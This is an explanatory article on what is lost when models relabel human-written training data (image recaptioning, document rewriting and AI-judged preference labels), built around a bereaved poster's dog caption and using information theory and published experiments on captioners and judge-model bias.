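# What is lost about human intent when models relabel human-written data

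## What does it mean to relabel human-written data with a model?

Systems that generate text or images learn from examples, many of them written by people, such as photo captions, web pages, answers to questions, and judgments about which of two answers is better. Relabeling means replacing a human-written caption, text or judgment in a training set with one from a model, called the relabeler. The practice is routine. Oh, Park and colleagues call image collections with model-written captions "now standard" for training image generators (*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, 2026). Wang and Renda call machine rewrites of documents "a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora", the huge text collections on which language models first train (*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, 2026).

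Developers relabel human-written data because it is noisy. A caption on a web page may have nothing to do with the picture, and a tired annotator may click the wrong button. But the original can also contain information that only its author could have supplied, and a model that removes the noise may remove that information too. The risk depends largely on what input the model receives.

Suppose Marta's father died in March and she took in his dog. She posts a photograph of the dog on an online forum with the caption "Dad's beagle Otis. Still waits by the door at six." The dog is actually a basset hound. Some weeks later, she asks a chatbot how long it will take to stop missing her father. The service shows her two replies and asks which is better. One opens with condolences, says that everyone grieves at their own pace, and suggests that she be gentle with herself. The other says that she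 will probably always miss him, and that it will hurt less often. She picks the second, blunter reply.

### Captions and texts

Alt-text is the text that a web page attaches to an image, written by whoever posted the image. Recaptioning replaces alt-text with a description from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

The simplest recaptioning uses only the image. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) document how they built an image generator. They cropped each picture to its central square, shrank it if it was larger than 512 by 512 pixels, and for most of their datasets gave it to a vision-language model with a single instruction: "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." Their 168 million images included 98 million from a Flickr collection and 4.8 million from a collection of Reddit posts. *RedCaps* (2021), which introduced the Reddit collection,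 lists what each post contains besides the picture, including the poster's caption, the score from other users' votes, and information about the author and the time of posting. The relabeler received none of that. For Marta's photograph it would produce something like "A brown and white basset hound sits on a wooden floor in front of a closed door, with soft light falling from a window on the left." The breed is now right, but her father, the dog's name, the hour and the waiting are missing because the developer discarded the caption before relabeling.

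Other developers show the model the alt-text. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) includes the prompt used to produce a billion such captions. The prompt gives the model the page title and alt-text to use as a guide, with brand names as an example of what to carry over. It also tells the model to leave out anything it cannot tell with certainty from the image. "Otis" might be kept under that prompt, much as a brand name would, but the six o'clock habit probably would not, since no photograph can establish it.

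Some pipelines add a checking stage that pushes the same way. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), one model received each of 500,000 images together with its original caption and wrote new descriptions, including a paragraph of three to six sentences. A second model scored the paragraph from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the image, and a score below 5 sent it back for another try. A true sentence about Marta's father can earn nothing on that scale and may well lose points. (The same pipeline did keep the original caption in the dataset beside the new ones, which costs almost nothing.)

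Rewriting a human text is a different operation, because the relabeler receives all of the author's words. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two versions, in which a model is prompted to rewrite documents from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, either in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's or as a conversational series of questions and answers containing the same information. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used rephrasing to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

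A rewriter can keep every stated fact and still discard the wording, order and tone. Marta's caption might become "Otis is a beagle owned by the author's father. He waits by the door at six o'clock each day." This version keeps the name and the hour but drops the word "still", which was the caption's only sign that anyone had died, so the father now seems to be alive. It also repeats the mistake of calling Otis a beagle, which a rewriter couldn't correct without the photograph.

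### Judgments and answers

Marta's choice between the two replies is a preference label, a record of which of two responses someone judged better. Such labels drive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply them. The developer starts from a language model that already follows instructions and collects people's comparisons between pairs of responses. A reward model then learns to score responses in a way that fits those comparisons, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

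$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the response the person chose, *y_l* is the one they passed over, and *r* is the score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If one scores 2 points higher, it has about an 88 percent chance of being chosen.

That formula has no symbol for Marta. The score *r* is the same function no matter who chooses, so her bereavement and her taste for plain speech become hidden context, which affected her judgment but is not recorded in the data. Much of the detail is lost before any relabeling begins. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some early projects asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response, on an eight-point scale, and then reduced the answer to a binary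 signal for training.

A developer who distrusts a preference label can adjust for the chance that it is wrong or let a model overrule it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes the first approach. It assumes that one general model of human intention underlies people's choices and that outside factors sometimes flip the label. It estimates how likely a flip is for each pair from the content of the prompt and the two responses, then uses that estimate in training. The second approach relies on a judge model, a language model that scores or compares responses, to decide the label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, in which judge models did most of the work under human guidance. In Marta's case, a judge would receive her question and the two replies but no information about her. If it favored the gentle reply, a developer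 who trusted it would reverse her label, and the reward model would learn the opposite of what she chose.

When a model supplies all the preference labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic. As Lambert describes it, a feedback model receives a prompt, principles from a written list, and two responses from an existing RLHF dataset. It picks the response that is better and closer to the principles. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B; now the model more often reasons in writing before choosing. The rest of the pipeline is unchanged. People still influence the labels by writing the principles, which they do once for everybody.

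In the fifth operation, a model writes the answer or label for an item that no person ever answered or judged. Two well-known early datasets of this type are Alpaca, with 52,000 prompts and model-written answers, and UltraFeedback, a collection of synthetic preference labels. The relabeler sees the prompt, or the prompt and the candidate responses, and has no human answer or label to discard. The data lacks the choice Marta would have made if someone had asked her. This is harder to study than a deletion because there is no original to compare with the model's version.

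Answers of this sort usually feed distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so it learns how likely the alternatives are as well as the top choice. In everyday use, the word also covers training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers as if people had written them. In a newer variant, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades it token by token. All of these methods use the teacher as the standard. If the teacher's answers leave out something that people would have included, the student has nowhere else to learn it unless the developer mixes human data back in.

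### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to relabel with a model is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for an AI label, so the gap has grown from roughly tenfold to at least a hundredfold. Buying human labels is also slow and awkward. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small, delivery can run over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a good share of the early batches.

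Cost also favors using models to caption images. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) calls human captions "prohibitively expensive" for hundreds of millions of images. It presents an open dataset of 103.8 million images with captions from four models. Building the dataset took about 175,000 GPU hours. Recaptioning took 79 percent of that time, or around five seconds per image.

Another attraction of relabeling with a model is consistency. People disagree with one another and with themselves, and some of that disagreement is label noise, meaning variation unrelated to what the label should measure. A model with a fixed prompt labels the millionth item in much the same way as the first. But its errors are also more consistent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data "low-noise and high-bias". Scattered human errors partly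 cancel out in a large dataset, whereas a model's errors tend to lean in one direction and accumulate. They can look harmless, as in one public set of recaptions that Oh and colleagues audited, where every caption opened with a stock phrase like "The image shows".

Relabeling also works, by the measures developers use. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *RICO* that alt-text is often uninformative or unrelated to the picture. Image generators that train on detailed model-written captions follow prompts much better. For text, Wang and Renda had a model rewrite its own training data and then trained a new model of the same size on the result. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best run on the natural data alone. This is striking because no larger model supplied extra knowledge. For preferences, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*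 scored higher on average than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

These gains are real, but they are specifically in predicting text, drawing what a prompt asks for, and matching a benchmark's answer key. None of those scores would change if one caption left out Marta's father. Models have also replaced human work more in some areas than in others. According to Lambert, they have largely taken over writing training answers, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage.

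### What a replacement can remove

Four things can be lost when a model's version replaces a person's. Marta's caption and her choice of reply contain examples of each.

| What may go | In the caption | In the choice of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only the author knew | The dog's name, whose dog it was, what it does at six | That her father died in March, and that she has had months of soft condolences |
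| The author's feeling or stance | The grief in "still" | Impatience with being comforted |
| Differences between people | Her brother would have posted the same picture with a joke | Her brother would have picked the gentle reply |
| Plain mistakes | "Beagle" for a basset hound | A slip of the finger, had she made one |

Removing mistakes is the only change that always helps. Whether losing other information matters depends on what the data is for. An image generator can learn to draw a basset hound by a door without the mention of Marta's father. Such details matter more for value learning, which means inferring what people want from what they say, choose and do, so that a system can act on it.

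One replacement tends to remove several of these at once. The image-only caption corrects the breed but also deletes the mention of the father. The cases are even harder to tell apart in preference labels, because Marta's considered choice of the blunt reply is stored as a single bit, the same one a misclick would have left.

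## Can a relabeler recover what it was never shown?

A photograph of a basset hound by a door does not show whose dog it was. A good vision-language model might still guess that the dog is waiting for someone, and perhaps that this person has died. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can separate what such a guess adds from what Marta's caption added, and measure the difference.

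### What a label adds to its item

Let *Z* be the author's intent or state, such as Marta's grief. Let *X* be the item the relabeler sees (the photograph), *H* the human label (Marta's caption), and *L* the relabel (the model's description). For a preference label, *X* is the prompt with its two replies, *H* is Marta's choice, and *L* is the judge model's choice.

The mutual information *I(Z;H)* measures how much learning *H* reduces uncertainty about *Z* on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and is zero exactly when *H* and *Z* are independent. The conditional version, *I(Z;H|X)*, measures how much *H* adds once *X* is known. It is the relevant quantity here because training data normally keep the item next to its label. By the chain rule, the information two variables provide together equals what one provides plus what the other adds once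 the first is known.

$$I(Z; X,H) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;H \mid X)$$

Suppose the relabeler works from *X* alone. Any random numbers it uses to choose its words are unrelated to Marta. Among all the people who might have posted this exact photograph, the description is therefore independent of what they felt, so *I(Z;L|X)* = 0. The picture and its original caption together carried *I(Z;X)* + *I(Z;H|X)* of information about her. The picture and its new description carry only *I(Z;X)*, so relabeling loses *I(Z;H|X)*, which is everything the caption revealed about her beyond the picture.

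That derivation does not depend on the model's skill, so a better captioner does not reduce the loss. A model might have learned that people often photograph a dead relative's dog, and it might assign grief exactly the right probability. But *I(Z;X)* already includes this knowledge of what such pictures usually mean.

Now suppose the relabeler sees *H* as well, as it does when a prompt includes the alt-text or when the task is to rewrite a document. The chain rule splits the same quantity in two ways:

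$$I(Z;H,L \mid X) = I(Z;H \mid X) + I(Z;L \mid X,H) = I(Z;L \mid X) + I(Z;H \mid X,L)$$

The relabel depends only on *X*, *H* and chance, so *I(Z;L|X,H)* is zero. The last term cannot be negative. Hence

$$I(Z;L \mid X) \le I(Z;H \mid X)$$

This is the data processing inequality, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Information measures* prove by the same steps. The shortfall is *I(Z;H|X,L)*, or what a reader who had both the picture and the rewrite could still learn about *Z* from Marta's caption. It is zero if the rewrite keeps everything in the caption that bears on *Z*. The rewrite that dropped "still" had a shortfall, because a reader who then saw the original would learn that someone had gone.

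Both results concern information that isn't in the item itself. Correcting "beagle" loses no such information, because the breed is visible to a reader who can recognize the dog.

### A coin that nobody can see

Suppose that half the people who send the chatbot Marta's question want plain speech and half want comfort, and that nothing in their wording shows which. *Z* is then a fair coin, invisible in *X*. People misread and misclick, so let each human label match *Z* 80 percent of the time. The uncertainty that remains after one label is the entropy of an 80–20 split, written *h*(0.2), and the label carries the rest:

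$$I(Z;H \mid X) = 1 - h(0.2) = 1 - 0.72 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A judge model reads the prompt and the two replies and always picks the gentle one, so its label carries 0 bits of information. It would still easily beat human labelers on a consistency test, because its labels would never disagree, while two human labels for the same *Z* would disagree 32 percent of the time.

The difference grows with more labels. Imagine that everyone in a bereavement group shares the same *Z*, and that they label independently.

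| Number of labels | Human majority matches *Z* | Model majority matches *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 50% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 50% |

The right-hand column never changes because the models produce every label from *X*, even when there are a thousand labels, so the first result applies to the whole collection. Rewording the prompt, sampling more randomly or buying labels from five vendors would change the labels without connecting any of them to *Z*.

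The results in the human column also hold only under certain conditions. If each of the 21 people had tossed a separate coin, their majority would describe the group but give little information about Marta. And if they all made the same mistakes, adding people would help much less.

A relabeler that sees the human label can also lose part of the information. If it copies each label but reverses one in ten at random, the result matches *Z* 74 percent of the time instead of 80, and the information falls from 0.28 to 0.17 bits. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a stronger form of the inequality for this case. A step that reverses a fraction δ of labels passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information, which is 64 percent when one in ten is reversed.

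### Where the argument stops

The loss is real only if the human label contained information that the item does not. An author's label usually contains such information, but an annotator's may not, because a hired annotator who sees only the photograph has the same information as the model. *I(Z;H|X)* is then zero for the annotator too, so the better label comes from whichever infers the author's intent from *X* more accurately. In some tests of emotion labels, that is the model. Replacing an annotator's guess with a model's can therefore bring the data closer to what the author meant.

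The argument also assumes that the relabeler was not trained on the original post. Vision-language models are trained on web pages, and if Marta's post was among them, a recaption might name Otis even though the name wasn't in the input. The relabel then depends on *X* and on the model's weights *W*, and the derivation above gives *I(Z;L|X)* ≤ *I(Z;W|X)*. Beyond what *X* reveals, the relabel can contain no more information about Marta than the weights do. The weights could retain most of the information in a famous photograph's caption if thousands of pages repeat it, but they probably retain almost none from a single forum post.

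A different objection concerns the word "information". Mutual information credits a label with everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract from it, and no real learner is like that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense the encrypted text reveals as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation would break the code. For anyone who can't break it, it reveals almost nothing. They define usable information, or *V*-information, relative to the set *V* of predictors that a learner is able to use:

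$$I_{\mathcal V}(L \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid L)$$

Here *H_V(Z)* is the lowest average error that any predictor in *V* achieves without the label, and *H_V(Z|L)* is the lowest with the label. Error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If *V* is smaller, processing can increase the measured information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that such a transformation creates no information and "can only make existing information more usable".

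A relabel can therefore contain less information than the original and still be more useful for training. Suppose a model reads Marta's caption and writes "The author misses her late father." This omits the dog's name and the hour, but a small model that would never work out what "still" implies may predict Marta's state better from the relabel. Similarly, a detailed recaption puts a layout that was already in the pixels into words that an image generator can learn from.

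In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to explain why model-written data helps at all, when the data processing inequality seems to rule it out. Their leading example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman chess from the rules and games against itself. It learned a great deal from the perspective of an observer with limited computation, but almost nothing from that of an observer with unlimited computation, because the rules already determine everything about chess. They also trained language models to predict what three very simple programs do to a row of 64 cells over 48 steps. The models mastered one program's output almost at once, made no progress on another's, and kept improving on the third's as training went on. Although the programs were about equally simple, only the third produced much of what Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity,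 the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract.

This helps to explain how Wang and Renda could improve a model with rewrites of its own training data, but it does not let a relabeler recover the missing information about Marta's father. Xu and colleagues prove that if a label is independent of *Z*, it has no usable information about *Z* for any learner. Computation can make the information in *X* easier to use, but *X* never contained any information about the coin. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity does not measure whether structure is relevant to a particular task, so a dataset's epiplexity could rise a lot while the dataset lost all trace of the people who wrote it.

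### Are model labels low-noise and high-bias?

In the coin example, the judge model has no noise at all, and for everyone who wants plain speech it is wrong every time. This is an extreme case of Lambert's rule of thumb that human data are high-noise and low-bias while synthetic preference data are the reverse. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, supply a formula that makes the rule testable. For the average of *k* labels, the expected squared error is

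$$\underbrace{\mu^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\gamma V}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}}_{\text{noise}}$$

where μ is the average error, *V* is the variance of a single label and γ is the correlation between different labelers' errors. Buying more labels shrinks only the last term. If Lambert is right, human error should sit mostly in that term and model error mostly in the first two.

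**Noise.** Early measurements agreed with the rule. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated human feedback with models, reported a variance below 0.2 for single model annotators and 0.34 for people. Later repeat tests found models less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and on one question 56 percent did. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary data. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and measured self-agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual standard. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507.

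All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and this kind of error is inexpensive to reduce anyway. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time, and at less than a cent per label, a developer can afford 11 runs. Repetition did not remove a preference for whichever answer came first. For one judge, GPT-4o-mini, this preference decided the majority verdict in favor of the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

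Human labels are sometimes consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. When raters agree this closely, differences among them are unlikely to explain a large gap between their ratings and a judge model's.

**Shared error.** The evidence for the other half of the rule is stronger. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. To measure how much the panel was worth, Kohli converted it into an equivalent number of independent voters:

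$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With an average error correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding judges with the same correlation would bring the equivalent number closer to its limit of 1/0.39, so a panel of any size would stay below 2.6. Human panels scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on this measure across three datasets, although that estimate draws ten labels at random from each item's pool and treats the people as interchangeable.

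Stronger models do not fix this, and may make it worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known better answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from smaller open models correlated at about 0.2. The experiment does not identify the cause. The best available judges tend to misread the same cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have read people correctly.

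The rule treats bias as a property of the judge, but bias also depends on whose ratings the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored 1,600 summaries with one model and compared the scores with those of two groups of people. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 for five crowdworkers. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the model did. Using a judge 64 times larger did not eliminate this difference. The same labels would be fairly accurate for a developer who wants expert judgment but nearly useless for one who wants to know what the crowd likes.

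Amin and colleagues found a case where the rule fails. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people of a particular gender, who said whether they personally found it toxic. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of that group would find the comment toxic. The GPT models' estimates had lower variance and lower bias than the human estimates, which tended to be too low. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

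That large advantage fits the information argument. The percentage of women who find a given comment toxic depends only on the comment and the group. No author has private information about it, so a good reader of *X* can estimate it well. But if the target is whether the comment hurt one particular woman, her own rating carries information that the model's estimate lacks.

A developer who has some human labels can use them to estimate a model's bias and correct for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) does this by combining human and model labels. But when the item doesn't reveal *Z*, all the information about *Z* in the combined labels comes from the human ones.

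## What do recaptioned images lose?

People attach text to pictures for many reasons besides describing them. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski et al., 2023) cites guidance from the W3C, the web standards body, that alt-text conveys an image's meaning and intent and need not describe it literally. The same photograph of a kettle needs different text in a shop than in a safety notice.

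In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) distinguish a description, which replaces an image for someone who can't see it, from a caption, which accompanies the image and adds what it doesn't show. They collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both. The two texts for an image resembled each other more than texts paired at random, but their contents differed. Descriptions had more adjectives, such as those in "white shirt" and "dark hair", while captions had more proper names, such as "San Francisco" and "Tour de France". Captions were slightly shorter on average, but their vocabulary was about 50% larger.

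Marta's line about Otis is a caption in this sense. She assumes readers can see the picture and tells them something it doesn't show.

Kreiss and colleagues class alt-text as description, but the people who write it usually know the page around the picture and write for that page. Blind and low-vision readers value text written this way. If a news story shows two politicians, they want to know who the politicians are and what they are doing there, as well as what the scene looks like. Image datasets often keep the alt-text and discard the page, so the reason for the text may be unclear even before recaptioning. Recaptioning then replaces the text with a description, whatever the original was for.

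### Why developers replaced alt-text

Many alt-texts describe their images very poorly. Segalis and colleagues give the example of a portrait whose alt-text names the sitter and the photographer but leaves out the clothes, the pose and the background. Some alt-texts are unrelated to the image, such as "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets. Home Design Ideas" for a picture of Indian food.

Their remedy was an early form of today's practice. They adapted PaLI, a Google captioning model, using human captions for 100 images, had it relabel 10 million photographs, and continued training the image generator Stable Diffusion on the result. Human raters judged whether generated images followed their prompts, and on one set of prompts the success rate rose from 29 to 48 percent. A control model trained on the same photographs with their original alt-text reached only 33 percent, so most of the gain came from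 the new captions. The difference showed in small words such as "near". Given the prompt "A pizza near a pineapple", the original model put the pineapple on the pizza, while the retrained one put it alongside.

Those prompts came from MS-COCO, a collection that researchers built by showing people pictures out of context and asking for descriptions. A generator trained on descriptions has an advantage on such a test. Segalis and colleagues say their method works partly because the training captions match later prompts more closely, and partly because the new captions contain more detail. The test is reasonable for an image generator, since people who want a picture tend to describe it.

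According to *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (Lai, Saveris and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 showed in 2023 that training on 95 percent synthetic captions could give superior results. The remaining 5 percent was alt-text. Some later recipes use no alt-text. Zeng and colleagues trained i1 entirely on long model-written captions, up to five per picture, and they note that most text-to-image models since DALL-E 3 have used synthetic captions. About two-thirds of the images in MONET came from collections whose captions were alt-text. Aubin and colleagues used four captioners because a single one would bias the dataset toward its own tendencies.

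The i1 project also shows that relabeling training data can lead to rewriting users' prompts. In trials on a smaller image collection, a generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 out of 1 on GenEval when given short prompts. GenEval tests whether the right objects appear with the right colors, counts and positions. When a language model first expanded each prompt into a paragraph, the score rose to 0.73. Zeng and colleagues therefore rewrite every prompt before i1 sees it. The rewriting model has instructions to keep every item the user mentioned, but a user who types six words still gets an image based on a paragraph that a model wrote, with details the user never chose.

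### What the poster knew

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Altogether*, assume that whoever posts an image probably knows best what is in it. Their example is a photograph with the alt-text "common iguana, 06/01/2004". A hired annotator with a few minutes might write "lizard". So they asked annotators to correct the alt-text against the image over several rounds, then trained a captioner on 23,000 images to do the same. The iguana's text became a sentence about its grey head, green body and the branch it was climbing.

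The new caption kept the species but dropped the date. The method relies on the poster's caption for what the image shows and treats everything else in it as error. It would probably keep a correct breed in Marta's caption, but the same rule would justify deleting the mention of her father.

To test their captioner, Xu and colleagues counted the noun phrases that a caption shared with a reference caption, using 500 images from Wikipedia. On this measure, which they call recall, alt-text scored 36.5 and GPT-4o, which saw only the image, scored 7.0. There are two problems with reading this fivefold gap as an advantage for the person who posted the image.

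Annotators had built the reference captions up from the same alt-text, so its phrases had a head start. The label "recall" also seems to be wrong. Recall is the share of the reference's phrases that appear in the caption, and precision is the share of the caption's phrases that appear in the reference:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{phrases in reference}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{phrases in caption}}$$

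Precision divides the number of matches by the number of phrases in the caption, and recall divides the same number by the phrases in the reference, so recall can exceed precision only when the caption has more phrases than the reference. Alt-texts in this project averaged 13 words and the references more than 80, yet the reported recall for alt-text is four times its reported precision of 9.3. The two columns are almost certainly swapped.

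On the corrected reading, alt-text contained 9.3 percent of the reference's noun phrases, about twice the 4.3 percent in GPT-4o's captions, and used far fewer words. The 36.5 figure then means that just over a third of the alt-text's noun phrases appeared in the finished reference. The rest were missing, at least word for word, after annotators had made the text fit the picture.

A cleaner comparison uses the same captioner with and without the alt-text. Giving the captioner the image's own alt-text raised both scores by about six points, from 20.9 to 27.3 and from 18.9 to 24.9. Alt-text from a different image did not help.

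When the alt-text is missing, a captioner sometimes guesses a specific name and gets it wrong. Without alt-text, the Altogether captioner called a great gray owl a northern saw-whet owl and a spider monkey a white-faced capuchin. It used the right names when the alt-text included them. Similarly, the model that Segalis and colleagues trained captioned a motorcycle "A green benelli motorcycle", although the original alt-text named it as a 2013 Ducati, which is a different make. Someone who later uses such a dataset can't tell these guesses from correct identifications, because the captions state both with the same confidence.

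### Which facts disappear

The effect on a trained model is easiest to see in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with texts. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a text. Training makes the numbers for each image more similar to those for its own text and less similar to those for other texts. CLIP can then do zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without further training. It compares a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a basset hound" and picks the closest. CLIP therefore has trouble using names that rarely appear in its training text.

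Xu and colleagues trained CLIP models on 5 billion images, varying the text paired with the images. The table gives the models' zero-shot accuracy, in percent, for the original alt-text, for captions a captioner model wrote from the image and its alt-text, and for captions the same captioner wrote from the image alone.

| Test | Alt-text | Model, with alt-text | Model, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
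| Average of 26 tests | 59.3 | 53.8 | 44.5 |
| Ten broad classes (CIFAR-10) | 93.1 | 90.4 | 88.6 |
| Cat and dog breeds (Pets) | 90.7 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 66.5 | 47.7 | 14.8 |
| Country of the photograph (Country211) | 18.8 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Facial expressions (FER-2013) | 45.1 | 42.1 | 25.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25.1 | 62.9 | 71.9 |

A model trained on image-only captions could still tell a dog from a truck. It was much worse at telling dog breeds apart than a model trained on human captions, and it lost most of its ability to name birds. Marta got her own dog's breed wrong, but posters as a group named breeds far better than this captioner did. Training on image-only captions improved digit recognition, so model captions are not worse than human ones in every way.

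The captioner was small even for 2024, with a text decoder of 1.3 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it was too small to carry over everything in the alt-text. Breeds and species are visible in the picture, so the loss in those rows comes from the captioner's lack of skill rather than from the limit on what a relabeler can recover. Better captioners should reduce that loss, and a current model would surely name more birds. The country may be recoverable from a picture that shows a street sign, but not from a close-up of a sandwich.

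A mix of 15 percent synthetic captions and 85 percent alt-text raised the average to 60.4, higher than either kind of text alone. For image generation, 100 percent synthetic captions gave the best result, tied with 95 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since a generator needs text that controls every detail of the picture, whereas CLIP has to pick one name from a very long list.

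### How much is really gone?

A fall in zero-shot accuracy can exaggerate how much a model failed to learn. Lai and colleagues at Apple trained CLIP models on about 300 million web images. They wrote short captions of one sentence, long captions of about 40 to 60 tokens, and "fusion" captions that worked the alt-text into a long description. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, both zero-shot and with a linear probe, which freezes the image network and trains a simple classifier on its output using ImageNet's own labels.

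| Training text | Zero-shot accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 65.70 | 78.34 |
| Short synthetic captions | 49.10 | no reliable figure |
| Long synthetic captions | 27.30 | 75.72 |
| Fusion captions | 38.98 | 75.53 |
| Short captions plus alt-text | 66.63 | 79.94 |
| Long captions plus alt-text | 66.18 | 79.96 |

(The published probe results for short captions repeat the row for short captions plus alt-text, including a zero-shot figure that contradicts the main results. That looks like a misprint, so the probe figure beside it is doubtful too.)

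Replacing alt-text with long captions lowers the zero-shot score by 38 points but the probe score by fewer than 3. The image network had learned features that distinguish the classes. The replacement mainly weakened the link between those features and the class names, and a set of labeled examples nearly restored it.

Some of the zero-shot loss may come from caption length rather than content. The test phrases are short, and Lai and colleagues suspect that a model trained on long captions handles them badly. A result from Zeng and colleagues supports this. Their generator scored 0.17 on short GenEval prompts. When they repeated each prompt 12 times, making it as long as the training captions without adding information, the score rose to 0.49.

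Length can't explain the whole gap, because short synthetic captions are about as brief as the test phrases and still fell 17 points behind alt-text. Lai and colleagues point to vocabulary, since alt-text mentioned more distinct entities than the synthetic captions did in a sample of 17,500 images. This fits the bird and dog results, where specific names were also the problem.

The probe can repair this loss because ImageNet's human labels supply the names that the captions left out. Nobody has a dataset labeled with whose dog each picture shows or why each person posted it, so that information can't be restored the same way.

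### Mixing and merging

So far, models have done better when trained on both alt-text and model captions than on fusion captions, which merge the two to combine the names in alt-text with the detail in model captions. In the Apple experiments, training on fusion captions alone gave a zero-shot score of 39 percent, compared with 66 percent for a plain mixture of long captions and alt-text. This may be because the fusion captioner is designed to remove alt-text details that it classifies as unnecessary.

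CapsFusion, another 2024 method, has a language model combine the alt-text with a machine-written caption without access to the image. Xu and colleagues object that the result may include things the image does not show. That is a fault if the text has to match the image, but it might be an advantage for a caption like Marta's, because a model without the image has no visual grounds for removing the mention of her father.

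Estimates of the best mix of alt-text and synthetic captions differ widely. For CLIP, Lai and colleagues found that 40 to 50 percent alt-text worked best, while Xu and colleagues found that 85 percent did. For image generators, the GenEval score in Lai and colleagues' tests peaked when half the captions were synthetic, but another measure of prompt-following kept improving as the synthetic share rose. Chatbots that also accept images appeared to need little alt-text. After fine-tuning, a small chatbot that had been trained on very detailed synthetic captions averaged 58.7 on a group of benchmarks, against 57.6 for one that had been trained on alt-text. These ratios depend on the captioner and the test, and they don't measure how much of the human text was worth keeping.

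### Particular objects and their kinds

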